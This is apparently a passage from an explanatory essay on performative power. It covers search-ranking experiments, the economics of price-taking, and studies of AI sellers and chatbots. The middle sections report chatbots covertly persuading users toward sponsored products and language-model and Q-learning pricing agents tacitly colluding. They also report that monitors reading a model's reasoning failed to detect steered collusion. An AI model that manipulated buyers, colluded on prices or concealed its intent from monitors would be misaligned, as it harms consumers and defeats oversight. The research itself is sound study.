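So far, the firm has used the same model to influence people and to make its own predictions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study firms that publish one model and use another. The commuting company could show drivers 14 minutes, which reduces the variance to 1, and privately forecast 10. The private forecast would have an error of 1, compared with 8 for the best honest strategy. A company that has to stand by its published forecast loses accuracy whenever it exaggerates, which is why the monopolist stops at 11. A separate private forecast avoids that loss. Sanguino Bautiste and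 colleagues also consider firms that hold back because deception might damage their reputation or drive users away, and find that this restraint does not protect users enough.

Performative power also doesn't measure whether people are better or worse off. In the commuting example, a longer forecast makes drivers calmer. Hardt and colleagues also work out a case where steering leaves people much worse off. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose finances deserve a score of at least 600, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 30 points before the effort outweighs the value of the loan. If the threshold is 600, people who deserve 570 will get in. A lender that anticipates this sets the threshold at 630. Its decisions are then accurate, but an applicant who deserves exactly 600 has to put in as much effort as the loan is worth.

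### Measuring the influence of rankings

A firm's performative power is defined by the largest effect among all the actions it could take, so measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower limit. Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring how the position of items on a page affects clicks. A platform could swap its first and second items for every user, so its performative power is at least the average effect of that swap on clicks, assuming that one person's clicks don't depend on what other people see.

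They apply the method to an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The search engine in that study ranked advertisements by a score, so comparing those just above and just below the cutoff for first place shows the effect of the place itself. Moving from second to first place added 48 clicks per 10,000 showings, a 21 percent increase over the second-place average of 233.

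Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the order of ordinary search results affects clicks. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Swapping the top two results reduced the original top result's share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Swapping the first and third reduced it by more than half.

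Whichever result the extension put first usually got the most clicks. Each of these rankings was therefore close to stable. A search engine that learned only from clicks could have started with any of them and received clicks that seemed to confirm it. Google's own order still fit users' interests best, since the result that Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

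The study took its design from the European Commission's case against Google, which led to a fine of 2.42 billion euros in 2017. The Commission found that Google had moved competing comparison-shopping sites down its results while showing its own service in prominent boxes. On searches that normally produce such a box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that moving the first result down one place and adding the box and advertisements reduced that result's clicks by 66 percent, or about 25 percentage points.

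These searches made up only 3.2 percent of the total, and the average effect of these changes over all searches is less than one percentage point. But a company that depends on shopping searches could lose most of its visitors. An average over everyone can hide a large effect on a few people, so what an investigator finds may depend on the population they choose.

To estimate how much traffic such a site might lose, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80 percent of its visitors come from Google, and that 70 percent of those arrive while the site holds one of the top two places. If rearranging the results diverts about 53 percent of these visitors, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. A firm can redirect a large share of traffic only if it reaches many of the visitors and strongly affects those it reaches.

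The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact figures may not hold for other users, though the Commission's case reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. The extension also changed only some of each person's searches, and people may trust the top result because it is usually a good one. A search engine that permanently put worse results first might lose some of that trust, and so some of its power.

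*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment on social media feeds. It used a browser extension to test five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a control group whose feeds were unchanged. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The study reports that a different ranking can reduce political polarization without making people use the platforms less. A platform's performative power can therefore extend to attitudes as well as clicks, and a platform that selects rankings only for engagement might not notice this effect.

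### Measuring the influence of AI answers and chatbots

Search engines and publishers increasingly place an AI-written answer above the list of links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found such answers on about 18 percent of Google searches in its data. People clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits without an AI answer, and they clicked through to other websites less often when there was one. The study was observational, so the difference may arise because questions that a short answer can settle are both more likely to produce an AI answer and less likely to lead to a click.

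*The Washington Post* ran an experiment before it launched an AI search feature in 2024. It showed 10,922 randomly chosen readers an AI answer citing up to five articles above the usual search results, and showed 26,639 others only the results. Both groups searched the same articles with the same software. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased how much they read in common.

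A chatbot can influence people through what it writes as well as the order in which it lists things. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared language models' effects on users' opinions with the results of four Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length before giving their views. The models changed opinions substantially, and mostly in the same direction as deliberation had. By that standard, considerable performative power over opinions can be benign.

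Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a seller directs that influence. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

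| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Position made little difference in this study, and the small gap between the first two groups could be chance. Persuasion raised the share of customers who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over neutral descriptions, so a shop that could instruct its chatbot to persuade would have a performative power of at least 0.34 over that choice. Moving the first search result down one place had an effect of 0.19 on a similar measure, though the two studies involved different people making different choices.

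The warning and labels made no statistically reliable difference. Only 22 percent of participants in the main persuasion group reported noticing any bias, and only 15 percent did when the chatbot hid its intent. This weakens the argument that competition will restrain a firm that steers its own users, since people are unlikely to leave over influence they don't notice. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and each used the system only once. Customers who use it repeatedly might become more suspicious or more trusting.

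The chatbot's effect on a customer came from a single conversation and did not depend on how many other customers the shop had, so a small bookshop could presumably influence each of its customers as much as a large one could. But Salvi and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so they measured how much influence the models can have when a seller asks for it. They did not test whether a model would learn to persuade from sales figures without being told to.

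## Whether AI agents learn to influence prices, alone and as copies

Experiments with AI sellers usually give each program the goal of maximizing its own profit and leave it to learn how its choices affect prices. Most of these markets have two to five firms, so each firm is large enough to have a significant effect on prices. Researchers mostly present the results as evidence about collusion, but a seller can exploit its influence on prices without colluding.

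### Price setting without collusion

Consider again two firms that each have costs of q² and face the demand P = 100 − Q.

| How the firms choose | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the price as given | 50 | 625 |
| Each counts its own price effect (Cournot) | 60 | 800 |
| Both restrict output to maximize their joint profit | 66.7 | 833 |

*Institutional AI* (2026), which uses a Cournot market to study AI agents, also places the Cournot equilibrium between price taking and monopoly. Moving from price taking to collusion raises a firm's profit by 208 dollars. The firm gains 175 dollars of this when both firms account for their own effects on the price but treat each other's output as fixed. Collusion adds only the other 33 dollars and is harder to sustain, because either firm could earn another 35 dollars by expanding from 16.7 units to 20.8 while the other keeps its output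 low. A firm that passes up this money must either expect something in return or have failed to notice the opportunity.

Many studies measure collusion by the profit gain. If π is the sellers' average profit, π_N their profit in the Nash equilibrium and π_M their profit under monopoly, then

**profit gain = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)**

Sellers can have a profit gain of zero without taking prices as given. Several of the studies use the same market, in which two firms post prices for slightly different products that cost 1 dollar to make. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the Nash price in this market as 1.47 dollars and the monopoly price as 1.93. If the firms took prices as given, both products would sell for 1 dollar. A program that charges 1.47 dollars therefore counts as fully competitive by this measure, although nearly a third of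 its price is markup.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

In the best-known early experiment, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) put Q-learning programs into this market. Q-learning keeps a score for every action in every situation and adjusts it according to the profit that follows. The program tries many actions at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score. The average profit gain was about 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

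Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices climbed back. The programs had therefore learned to use today's price to influence what the rival does tomorrow, an effect that Cournot's firms ignore.

Other algorithms and markets give different results. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were close to marginal cost in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, which favors options it has tried less often. Two UCB sellers kept the price 93 percent of the way from marginal cost to the highest price allowed. The Nash price here is practically marginal cost,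 as in Albrecht's example, so we cannot tell from a low price whether a program has learned its own effect on prices.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies traders instead of sellers. In its model, a few traders know an asset's true value, others buy and sell at random, and a market maker raises the price when total orders rise. The informed traders profit from the gap between the price and the true value, but their own orders narrow it.

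Suppose two informed traders can buy an asset worth 12 dollars more than its usual price, and each unit ordered raises the price by a dollar. Price takers would buy 12 units between them, which would close the gap and leave them no profit. If each trader accounts for its own effect on the price, it buys 4 units and makes 16 dollars. If the two act as a cartel, each buys 3 units and makes 18 dollars.

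Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times, in some cases for billions of periods. The programs consistently traded less than in the Nash equilibrium and earned more. But they could choose only among 15 order sizes, which in the example would run from 2.9 to 4.1 units, so they could not choose the price taker's 6 units. The experiment therefore shows that the programs did more than account for their own effects on the price, but it could not have shown them ignoring those effects.

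The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices reacted only loosely to new information, they learned to punish aggressive trading. An unusually large price movement indicated that someone had traded aggressively, and all the programs then did the same for a while. This kind of restraint was stronger when the programs were more patient.

With a lot of random trading, the programs held back because of a mistake in learning. Suppose a program places a large buy order when the random traders also happen to buy. The price jumps, the program loses money, and it gives large orders such a bad score that it hardly tries them again. If the random traders happen to sell instead, the program scores the large order too highly and repeats it until further results correct the overestimate. Only the underestimates persist, so the programs gradually stop trading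 aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". As with the sole seller who tracked only the average price, each program's behavior keeps it from correcting a false belief, but these traders profit from the mistake because they all make it.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set sensible prices without millions of practice rounds. The first study of them as sellers, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), used Calvano's market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues first tested how well different models priced as monopolists, and chose GPT-4 on that basis. A monopolist has no one to collude with, so this tested whether a model could learn its own effect on demand.

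Fish and colleagues then had GPT-4 run two competing firms. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand curve. The copies could communicate only through their prices. Prices settled above the Nash level, and were higher when the instructions emphasized not undermining profitability than when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

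In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 choose quantities, as in the examples used here, and an investment that lowers costs. They first set it against a firm that always produced its Cournot quantity. GPT-4 settled on the Cournot quantity in all three runs, after an average of 30 periods. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. The firms started at the equilibrium, so it was not difficult to find. But a price taker would have increased its output from there, since the price was above its cost. GPT-4 took its own effect on the price into account, although it had only its past results to learn from.

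Two copies of GPT-4 went further, cutting output to as little as half the Cournot quantity over nine runs of 300 periods. The average price ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the Cournot price, and at times it was double.

In a market of five firms with shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Cournot level. The four larger firms produced less than in equilibrium. The smallest produced more, and its profit rose to more than twice the equilibrium level. This is expected of a small firm that considers only its own effect, because its best reply to a high price is to produce more. The same model ran all five firms, so the difference in behavior came from their positions in the market rather than the model's design. There were only three runs, but a six-firm market gave similar results.

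*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods, starting near the Nash price, with 20 runs for each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Average price (dollars) | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
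| Maximize profit, and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximize profit, and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximize profit, with the problem stated in symbols | 2.83 | −1.31 |

Telling the models to avoid collusion made buyers pay more and firms earn less. If both firms had steadily charged the average price of 1.90 dollars, they would have made almost the full monopoly profit, so prices must have swung widely or differed between the firms. Stating the problem in symbols pushed prices far above the monopoly level and profits far below the competitive level. A high price can therefore result from incompetence as well as skill. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, responded better to instructions not to collude.

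How a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high, even for identical products, when they chose a new price every period and saw the raw record of both firms' recent prices. When two models instead worked from summaries and updated a range of prices every 25 periods, their prices moved toward marginal cost. In this setup, failed attempts at a high price appeared only as low profits, so the models gradually lowered their prices.

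Mixed pairs could fall into a cycle in which one seller posted a high price and the other learned to price just below it. The first seller occasionally dropped its price to win back some customers, then raised it again. Both could keep their prices above cost without coordinating on a fixed price.

Restraint also weakens as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 36 percent with three patient language-model sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Two myopic sellers did not collude. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented sustained coordination. But different language models can apparently coordinate with each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier study of two firms choosing quantities, in which mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion.

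### Do high prices show intent?

Brown (2025) objected in the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues describe programs with no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior, as traders earning more than in the Nash equilibrium while each passes up an immediate gain that would cost the others money. They acknowledge that restraint caused by a learning mistake may not count as collusion under Calvano's stricter definition. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

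The disagreement affects predictions as well as terminology. Programs that avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation have a reason to continue, while those that do so because they never properly tested lower prices may stop once they test them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of the research, cites work by Abada and Lambin in which forcing algorithms to explore more pushed prices toward the competitive level.

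Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 restricted output deliberately, and give two pieces of evidence, neither conclusive. First, GPT-4 almost always chose the best level of investment, which they take to show that it could optimize. But that level was the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than the best output. Second, when they simulated both firms switching to their best responses, output returned to the Cournot level within about three rounds. But the simulated firms used a profit formula that GPT-4 never saw. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 found the right output against rivals that followed equilibrium or best-response rules, and departed from it only against copies of itself.

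Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it is colluding. The DeepSeek study altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The model's profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but another model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. Seven different models acting as judges also failed to track the change. The alteration may have made the model's reasoning less informative than usual. When the researchers explicitly told an unaltered model to collude, its reasoning did change noticeably.

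One objection is that such markets are too simple, because real firms face changing demand, unfamiliar competitors and regulators, which could make high prices harder to sustain. But according to the study, real markets also have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which make coordination easier. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed there, margins rose only if both adopted an algorithm.

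### Many small copies

If coordination fades as sellers multiply, a market of a hundred small AI sellers should be close to competitive, provided the sellers decide separately. Hadfield and Koh state a similar condition for AI shopping agents, which will sometimes buy things their owners don't want. They say prices will still reflect what people want if each agent has little effect on prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

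Suppose 10,000 agents each buy one unit too many or one too few. If their mistakes are independent, most cancel out, and total demand is typically wrong by about 100 units. If all the agents run the same model and make the same mistake, total demand is wrong by 10,000 units, although each agent's share of the market is as small as before.

The same applies to sellers who hold back output. In the market of a hundred small farms, each farm grows half a unit as a price taker and earns $12.50. Suppose some of them cut output together to maximize their combined profit, while the rest keep growing half a unit.

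| Farms that cut output together | Output of each | Price | Gain for each of them | Gain for each other farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 50.005 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.458 | 50.42 | 0.83% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.375 | 56.25 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.333 | 66.67 | 33% | (none left) |

The percentage gain depends on the combined market share of all the sellers whose decisions move together, so ten of the hundred farms acting together gain as much, in percentage terms, as one firm with a tenth of the market. If all hundred cut output, each gains 4.17 dollars, about 3,400 times what it could gain alone.

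Sellers would have trouble achieving this gain through ordinary collusion. If 99 farms each grow a third of a unit, the hundredth can grow 0.66 units and earn 22.00 dollars instead of 16.67. The extra output lowers the price by only 32 cents, which nobody would notice if random events move it by 5 dollars a day. In the two-firm market, a cheating firm lowers the price by 4.17 dollars. Retaliation therefore works much less well among a hundred sellers than among two, though copies of one program may not need it.

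### Holding the other copies fixed

Suppose each of the hundred farms runs the same program with the same information. The copies can't communicate, but each knows that the others are copies. How much should one of them produce?

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. A copy cannot affect what the others choose at the same moment, so it treats their output as fixed. If the others each grew a third of a unit, its best choice would be to grow 0.66. But every copy reasons this way, so they cannot all stay at a third. They are in equilibrium only at the Cournot quantities, where the price is 50.25 dollars and each farm earns about 1 percent more than a price taker.

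Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If a copy decides to grow a third of a unit, that is almost conclusive evidence that the other 99 are doing the same, so the copy compares only outcomes in which all the farms produce the same amount, q. Its profit is (100 − 100q)·q − 50q², which is highest at q = 1/3.

In terms of the price setter's rule, the two theories disagree about p′(q). For a causal reasoner it is −1, the amount by which one farm's extra unit lowers the price. For an evidential reasoner it is −100, because an extra unit from this farm is a sign of an extra unit from every farm. Intermediate cases are possible too. Let r be the share of any change in its own output that a copy expects to see in each of the others. Then p′(q) is −(1 + 99r), and each farm produces

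**q = 100/(201 + 99r)**

If r is 0.1, the price is $52.58. If r is 0.5, it is $60.08, about the same as in a Cournot market with only two firms.

Philosophers have argued about these theories since the 1960s, mainly over Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box and leave an open one containing a thousand dollars. Causal reasoners take both boxes, since the money is already in place. They would say that one farm's choice likewise doesn't affect the other farms' output, and that expanding is more profitable whatever the others do. To them, basing a choice on what it indicates about the others' choices is like leaving an umbrella at home to keep the rain away. Evidential reasoners reply that copies who reason their way earn 16.67 dollars each, while copies who reason causally earn only 12.62.

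In a third view, functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of a procedure that runs in a hundred places. This also leads to a third of a unit, without treating the choice as mere evidence.

A program could end up acting like an evidential reasoner without having any theory of decisions. The farm described earlier, with one percent of the market, would need about 100,000 days at each of two output levels to measure its effect on the price. If a hundred copies raise and lower their output on the same days, the price moves by ten dollars instead of ten cents, so ten days at each level are enough. Each copy's records then make its effect look a hundred times larger than it is, and a copy that trusts them will grow a third of a unit. If the copies experiment on different days, their records will eventually show the true effect.

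How a developer tests the program can have the same result. A version that holds back output wins if the developer compares whole markets but loses if they compare farms within one market, as with the firms in the two towns.

Copies that can read each other's code can restrict output even if they reason causally. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Tennenholtz showing that such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. On the farms, the program could set output at a third of a unit if every other farm runs the same code, and at half a unit otherwise. A farm that switched to another program would earn about $12.50 instead of $16.67, so no farm has a reason to switch.

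Demski's work on myopia explains why these cases matter. On one of his definitions, a myopic system declines some Pareto improvements, changes that would make some of its parts better off and none worse off. He had in mind a system in which each decision aims at a different reward, such as a forecaster that tries to get each answer right and never gives a less accurate answer to make the next one easier. If the system made every such improvement, it would behave as though it had a single goal.

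The hundred copies fit this description if each cares only about its own farm. Moving from half a unit to a third would make every copy better off, so a group that declines is myopic in Demski's sense. Buyers would lose more than the farms gain, but they are not among the parts. Demski warns that decisions which bargain with one another will move toward full agency. He argues that designers who want to keep a system myopic can't use a decision theory that would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He is not satisfied with the definition, because it identifies which improvements a system declines but not what the system is trying to do.

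### One program for many landlords

A real case of shared decision-making involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software reduced competition between landlords by using their private information to make its recommendations. Even a landlord with few apartments could then set rents based on competitors' information.

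In November 2025 the department and RealPage agreed on a settlement, subject to court approval. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The agreement bars its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and allows it to train on such data only once they are at least a year old. By then more than two dozen landlords and other companies had agreed to pay over $140 million in total to settle tenants' claims.

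The case depended on the sharing of private data. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that such sharing gives prosecutors direct evidence of a conspiracy. Landlords who separately used copies of the same public model would leave no such evidence, even if their rents rose together. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, is largely legal in the world's major economies. California passed a law in 2025 that makes it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of an agreement.

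## Holding a large agent to price taking by rule

A law against collusion leaves a single large seller free to exploit its own effect on the price. A stricter rule would require the seller, however large, to set its output as if it could not affect the price, as a small firm does. Economists debated such a rule in the 1930s as a way to run state-owned industries.

### Managers who must take prices as given

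Critics of socialism argued that planners could not work out what to produce without private markets. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered them in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He proposed that a Central Planning Board announce prices for materials and equipment, then raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus. Managers of state firms would treat the announced prices as fixed.

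Lange knew that many of these firms would be monopolies. In a passage that Makowski and Ostroy quote, he wrote that managers "certainly can and do influence prices by their decisions", and concluded that the board must impose price taking on them as an accounting rule.

His original version matched the price to average cost. In *A Note on Socialist Economics* (1936), Abba Lerner objected that this copied an incidental feature of competitive markets, which are efficient because price equals marginal cost. Lerner wanted managers to expand output whenever the price was above marginal cost, even if the firm then lost money. The rule would also cover purchases, so a firm that bought most of a country's copper would have to ignore that buying more raised the price.

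Lerner expected the rule to hold even as firms grew. In a footnote to *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937), he points out that under competition firms take prices as given only while conditions force them to. Managers who are following an instruction can keep taking prices as given after their firms have grown too large for competition to force them to.

Suppose a state firm is the sole seller from the earlier examples, with demand P = 100 − Q and marginal cost q. If the board announces a price of 60 dollars, the manager makes 60 units but buyers want only 40, so the board lowers the price. At 40 dollars, the manager makes 40 units and buyers want 60, so the board raises it. The search ends at 50 dollars and 50 units, as it would with a hundred small farms.

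If the manager disobeys, the same procedure leads the board to the monopoly price. Suppose the manager makes 33.3 units whatever the announced price. At 50 dollars buyers want 50 units, so the board sees a shortage and keeps raising the price until it reaches 66.7 dollars. The board could catch the manager only if it knew the firm's costs. A manager who reported double the true marginal cost would seem to follow the rule exactly, since the reported cost of the last unit would also be 66.7 dollars.

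Makowski and Ostroy note that Lange and Lerner assumed managers would not distort the board's information in this way. A manager whose pay rises with the firm's profit has a reason to distort it, because the monopoly output raises profit by a third. A fixed salary removes that incentive, but it also removes the manager's reason to respond to prices at all.

### The objections of Hayek and later critics

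Friedrich Hayek thought the rule would fail even with honest managers. In essays from 1935 and 1940, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he argued that firms discover the lowest cost of making something only by competing, when someone with a cheaper method undercuts the rest. If the board sets the price, an outsider with a better method has to convince officials instead of customers. Hayek accepted that a state monopolist might obey orders and forgo monopoly profits, but he expected waste to take their place.

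Hayek also asked what a manager should do on learning that the board is about to raise the price of steel. Lange's rule required managers to treat prices as constant, so this manager could not stock up in advance, which Hayek considered absurd. But if managers could act on their forecasts, someone would have to be responsible for the wrong ones, and neither Lange nor his ally H. D. Dickinson had said who.

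It is also hard to check whether a firm is following the rule. An auditor can establish what the firm spent, but Hayek pointed out that enforcing the rule would also require establishing what the manager could have done instead. Wiseman (1953) made the point more precisely in *Uncertainty, costs, and collectivist economic planning*. The true cost of a decision is what the best alternative would have earned, but the firm carries out only one plan, so the earnings of the others remain estimates. The check is weakest for large new investments, where mistakes matter most.

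Profit also cannot settle whether Lerner's managers are performing well. Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, described them as people told to pretend that they faced competition. Under private enterprise, profit shows whether a firm is doing well and determines how much it can invest. But Lerner wanted the state to take over the industries where profit is a poor guide to performance, and he proposed no other test.

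Wiseman doubted that it was efficient to make managers act on assumptions they believed to be false. Managers who knew that their results depended on a few rivals would take those rivals into account, which could easily lead to agreements with them. He preferred to let managers maximize profit and to regulate their behavior in detail.

According to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987), Lange promised Hayek a reply in 1940 but did not publish one for about 25 years. In 1945 a publisher asked Lange for a second edition of his study, but he eventually declined because his views had changed too much. Kowalik thinks he had moved toward a mixed economy of public and private firms.

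### Changing what the seller faces

Lerner also proposed a policy for large private firms, which he called counterspeculation. The government would promise to buy any amount of the product at a fixed price. In the example, if the government guarantees 50 dollars, making more no longer lowers the price, so a seller who cares only about profit makes 50 units without having to ignore any effect on the price.

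Milton Friedman noted that the guaranteed price would also have to be the maximum price for private sales. Otherwise the seller could sell 25 units privately at 75 dollars and the other 25 to the government at 50, and make a profit of 1,875 dollars, more than an ordinary monopolist would. The government also has to estimate the competitive price correctly. If it guaranteed 60 dollars, the seller would make 60 units and buyers would want only 40 of them.

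Lerner's idea inspired the economist William Vickrey to design payments that reward a seller for its full contribution to everyone else. Suppose the government pays the sole seller a bonus equal to the consumer surplus. The seller's income then equals the total surplus, which is highest at 50 units, so it produces 50 units even though it takes full account of its effect on the price. The bonus costs 1,250 dollars. Makowski and Ostroy observe that such schemes usually need outside money.

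### Capping bids in electricity markets

US electricity markets resemble Wiseman's alternative. Power plant owners may seek profit, but the market operator limits their bids when they have too much influence on the price. PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale market for a region from New Jersey to Illinois. When a transmission line reaches its limit, an area can be left dependent on a few nearby plants, even if there is plenty of power elsewhere.

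PJM then tests whether it could meet the area's demand without the supplier in question and the two largest others. This is stricter than testing whether a single supplier is pivotal. If buyers need 100 units and ten firms can make 12 each, no firm is pivotal alone. But without any three of them, the other seven can supply only 84 units, so every firm fails PJM's test. They would pass if each could make about 14.3 units. The test allows for the possibility that a few suppliers raise their bids together.

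Plant owners submit an estimate of their costs along with their ordinary offer, and PJM can use the estimate if they fail the test. Suppose a plant spends 28 dollars on gas and 4 dollars on maintenance and other running costs to produce a megawatt-hour. Its cost-based offer is 32 dollars, or about 35 with the ten percent that PJM lets owners add because costs are uncertain.

Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors the market, found in its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that the structure of local energy markets was not competitive in 2025, but that suppliers' behavior and the resulting prices were. The average price was 50.73 dollars per megawatt-hour, and some of its components indicate how closely offers followed costs.

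| Component | Contribution to the average price (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Offers above estimated cost | 3.56 |
| Offers below estimated cost | −3.72 |
| The ten percent allowance | 3.12 |
| Maintenance that varies with output | 3.40 |
| Sum | 6.36 |

Offers above and below cost almost canceled out, as they would under an effective rule, though nobody ran the same market without the rule for comparison. Monitoring Analytics also attributes $6.35 of the price to market power, which is within a cent of the sum of these four components. If it got the figure by adding them, nearly all of the market power it found was in the cost estimates rather than in markups above them. Owners who regularly offer power below their own estimated cost have probably overstated that cost.

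Owners can also get around the rule, because PJM does not automatically use the cost-based offer when an owner fails the test. It compares the two offers, and an owner can design the ordinary one to look cheaper at low output while charging more at high output. Monitoring Analytics has recommended since 2024 that PJM use the cost-based offer for every supplier that fails, but PJM has not done so. Regulators have approved an improved process that depends on new software. Monitoring Analytics complains in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that the software is years late and has no firm completion date.

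Hayek believed that no regulator could find the competitive cost without competition. A power plant's cost is unusually easy to estimate, because its main expense is fuel, which has its own market price. Hayek's objection applies more strongly to a plant that is allowed to run for only a limited number of hours a year. Each hour it runs today is an hour it can't run later, when power may be worth more, so its cost depends on a forecast of future prices. Allowances for such lost opportunities made up $1.28 of the average price in 2025.

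### When everyone ignores a real effect

Perfect obedience can also reduce both profit and total surplus. If the sole seller obeys the price-taking rule and each day produces the best output for the previous day's price, it alternates between 60 and 40 units forever, as in the earlier example. Its average profit is 1,100 dollars a day, compared with 1,250 if it stayed at 50 units, and total surplus is 2,400 dollars a day instead of 2,500.

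The usual remedy is damping, in which the seller moves only part of the way toward the output that the latest price recommends. If it moves a quarter of the way, it goes from 60 units to 55, then 52.5, and settles at 50. In general, let a be the fraction of the gap that it closes each day. Let b be the number of dollars by which the price falls when the seller responds fully to a one-dollar price rise. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

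**1 − a(1 + b)**

The seller settles down only if a is less than 2/(1 + b).

For one of a hundred small farms, b is 0.01, so a farm that adjusts fully each day is almost exactly right after one step. For the sole seller, b is 1, and full adjustment makes its output swing forever. If each unit lowered the price by two dollars, b would be 2 and the swings would double in size each day. A larger price taker therefore has to adjust more slowly, and the safe speed depends on the effect it ignores. If the seller does not know that effect, its designer must either know it or make the seller respond very slowly to any change. A hundred copies of one program that adjust on the same day have the same problem, because together they behave like the sole seller even though each copy's b is 0.01.

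Damping brings the seller to the right output in this market. In other markets, the equilibrium itself is harmful. The standard example is a fire sale, in which many investors have to sell the same asset at once to pay their debts.

Suppose a hundred investment funds each own one unit of an asset, which will be worth 100 dollars to the fund if it keeps it. Outside buyers can make less use of the asset, so the price falls by a dollar for every unit they buy. Each fund has borrowed 16 dollars and now has to repay it by selling part of its unit. If each sells a fifth, 20 units reach the market, the price falls to 80 dollars, and each fund receives the 16 dollars it owes.

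Before borrowing, a fund that correctly expected a price of 80 dollars would have calculated that another dollar of debt would make it sell an eightieth of a unit. That fraction would have been worth 1.25 dollars if kept, so the extra dollar of debt costs the fund 25 cents. But when every fund borrows another dollar, the price drops further and they all have to sell more to raise the same cash, so the cost to each fund is about 67 cents. Outside buyers gain about 33 cents of this through the lower price. The net loss is about 33 cents, which is 8 cents more than the 25 cents the fund calculated.

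In the earlier markets, a change in price only moved money between buyers and sellers. Here the transfer causes a net loss, because a dollar is worth 1.25 dollars to a fund that has to give up part of its asset to get it, but only a dollar to the buyer. If the funds had all borrowed slightly less, they could have compensated the buyers and everyone would have been better off.

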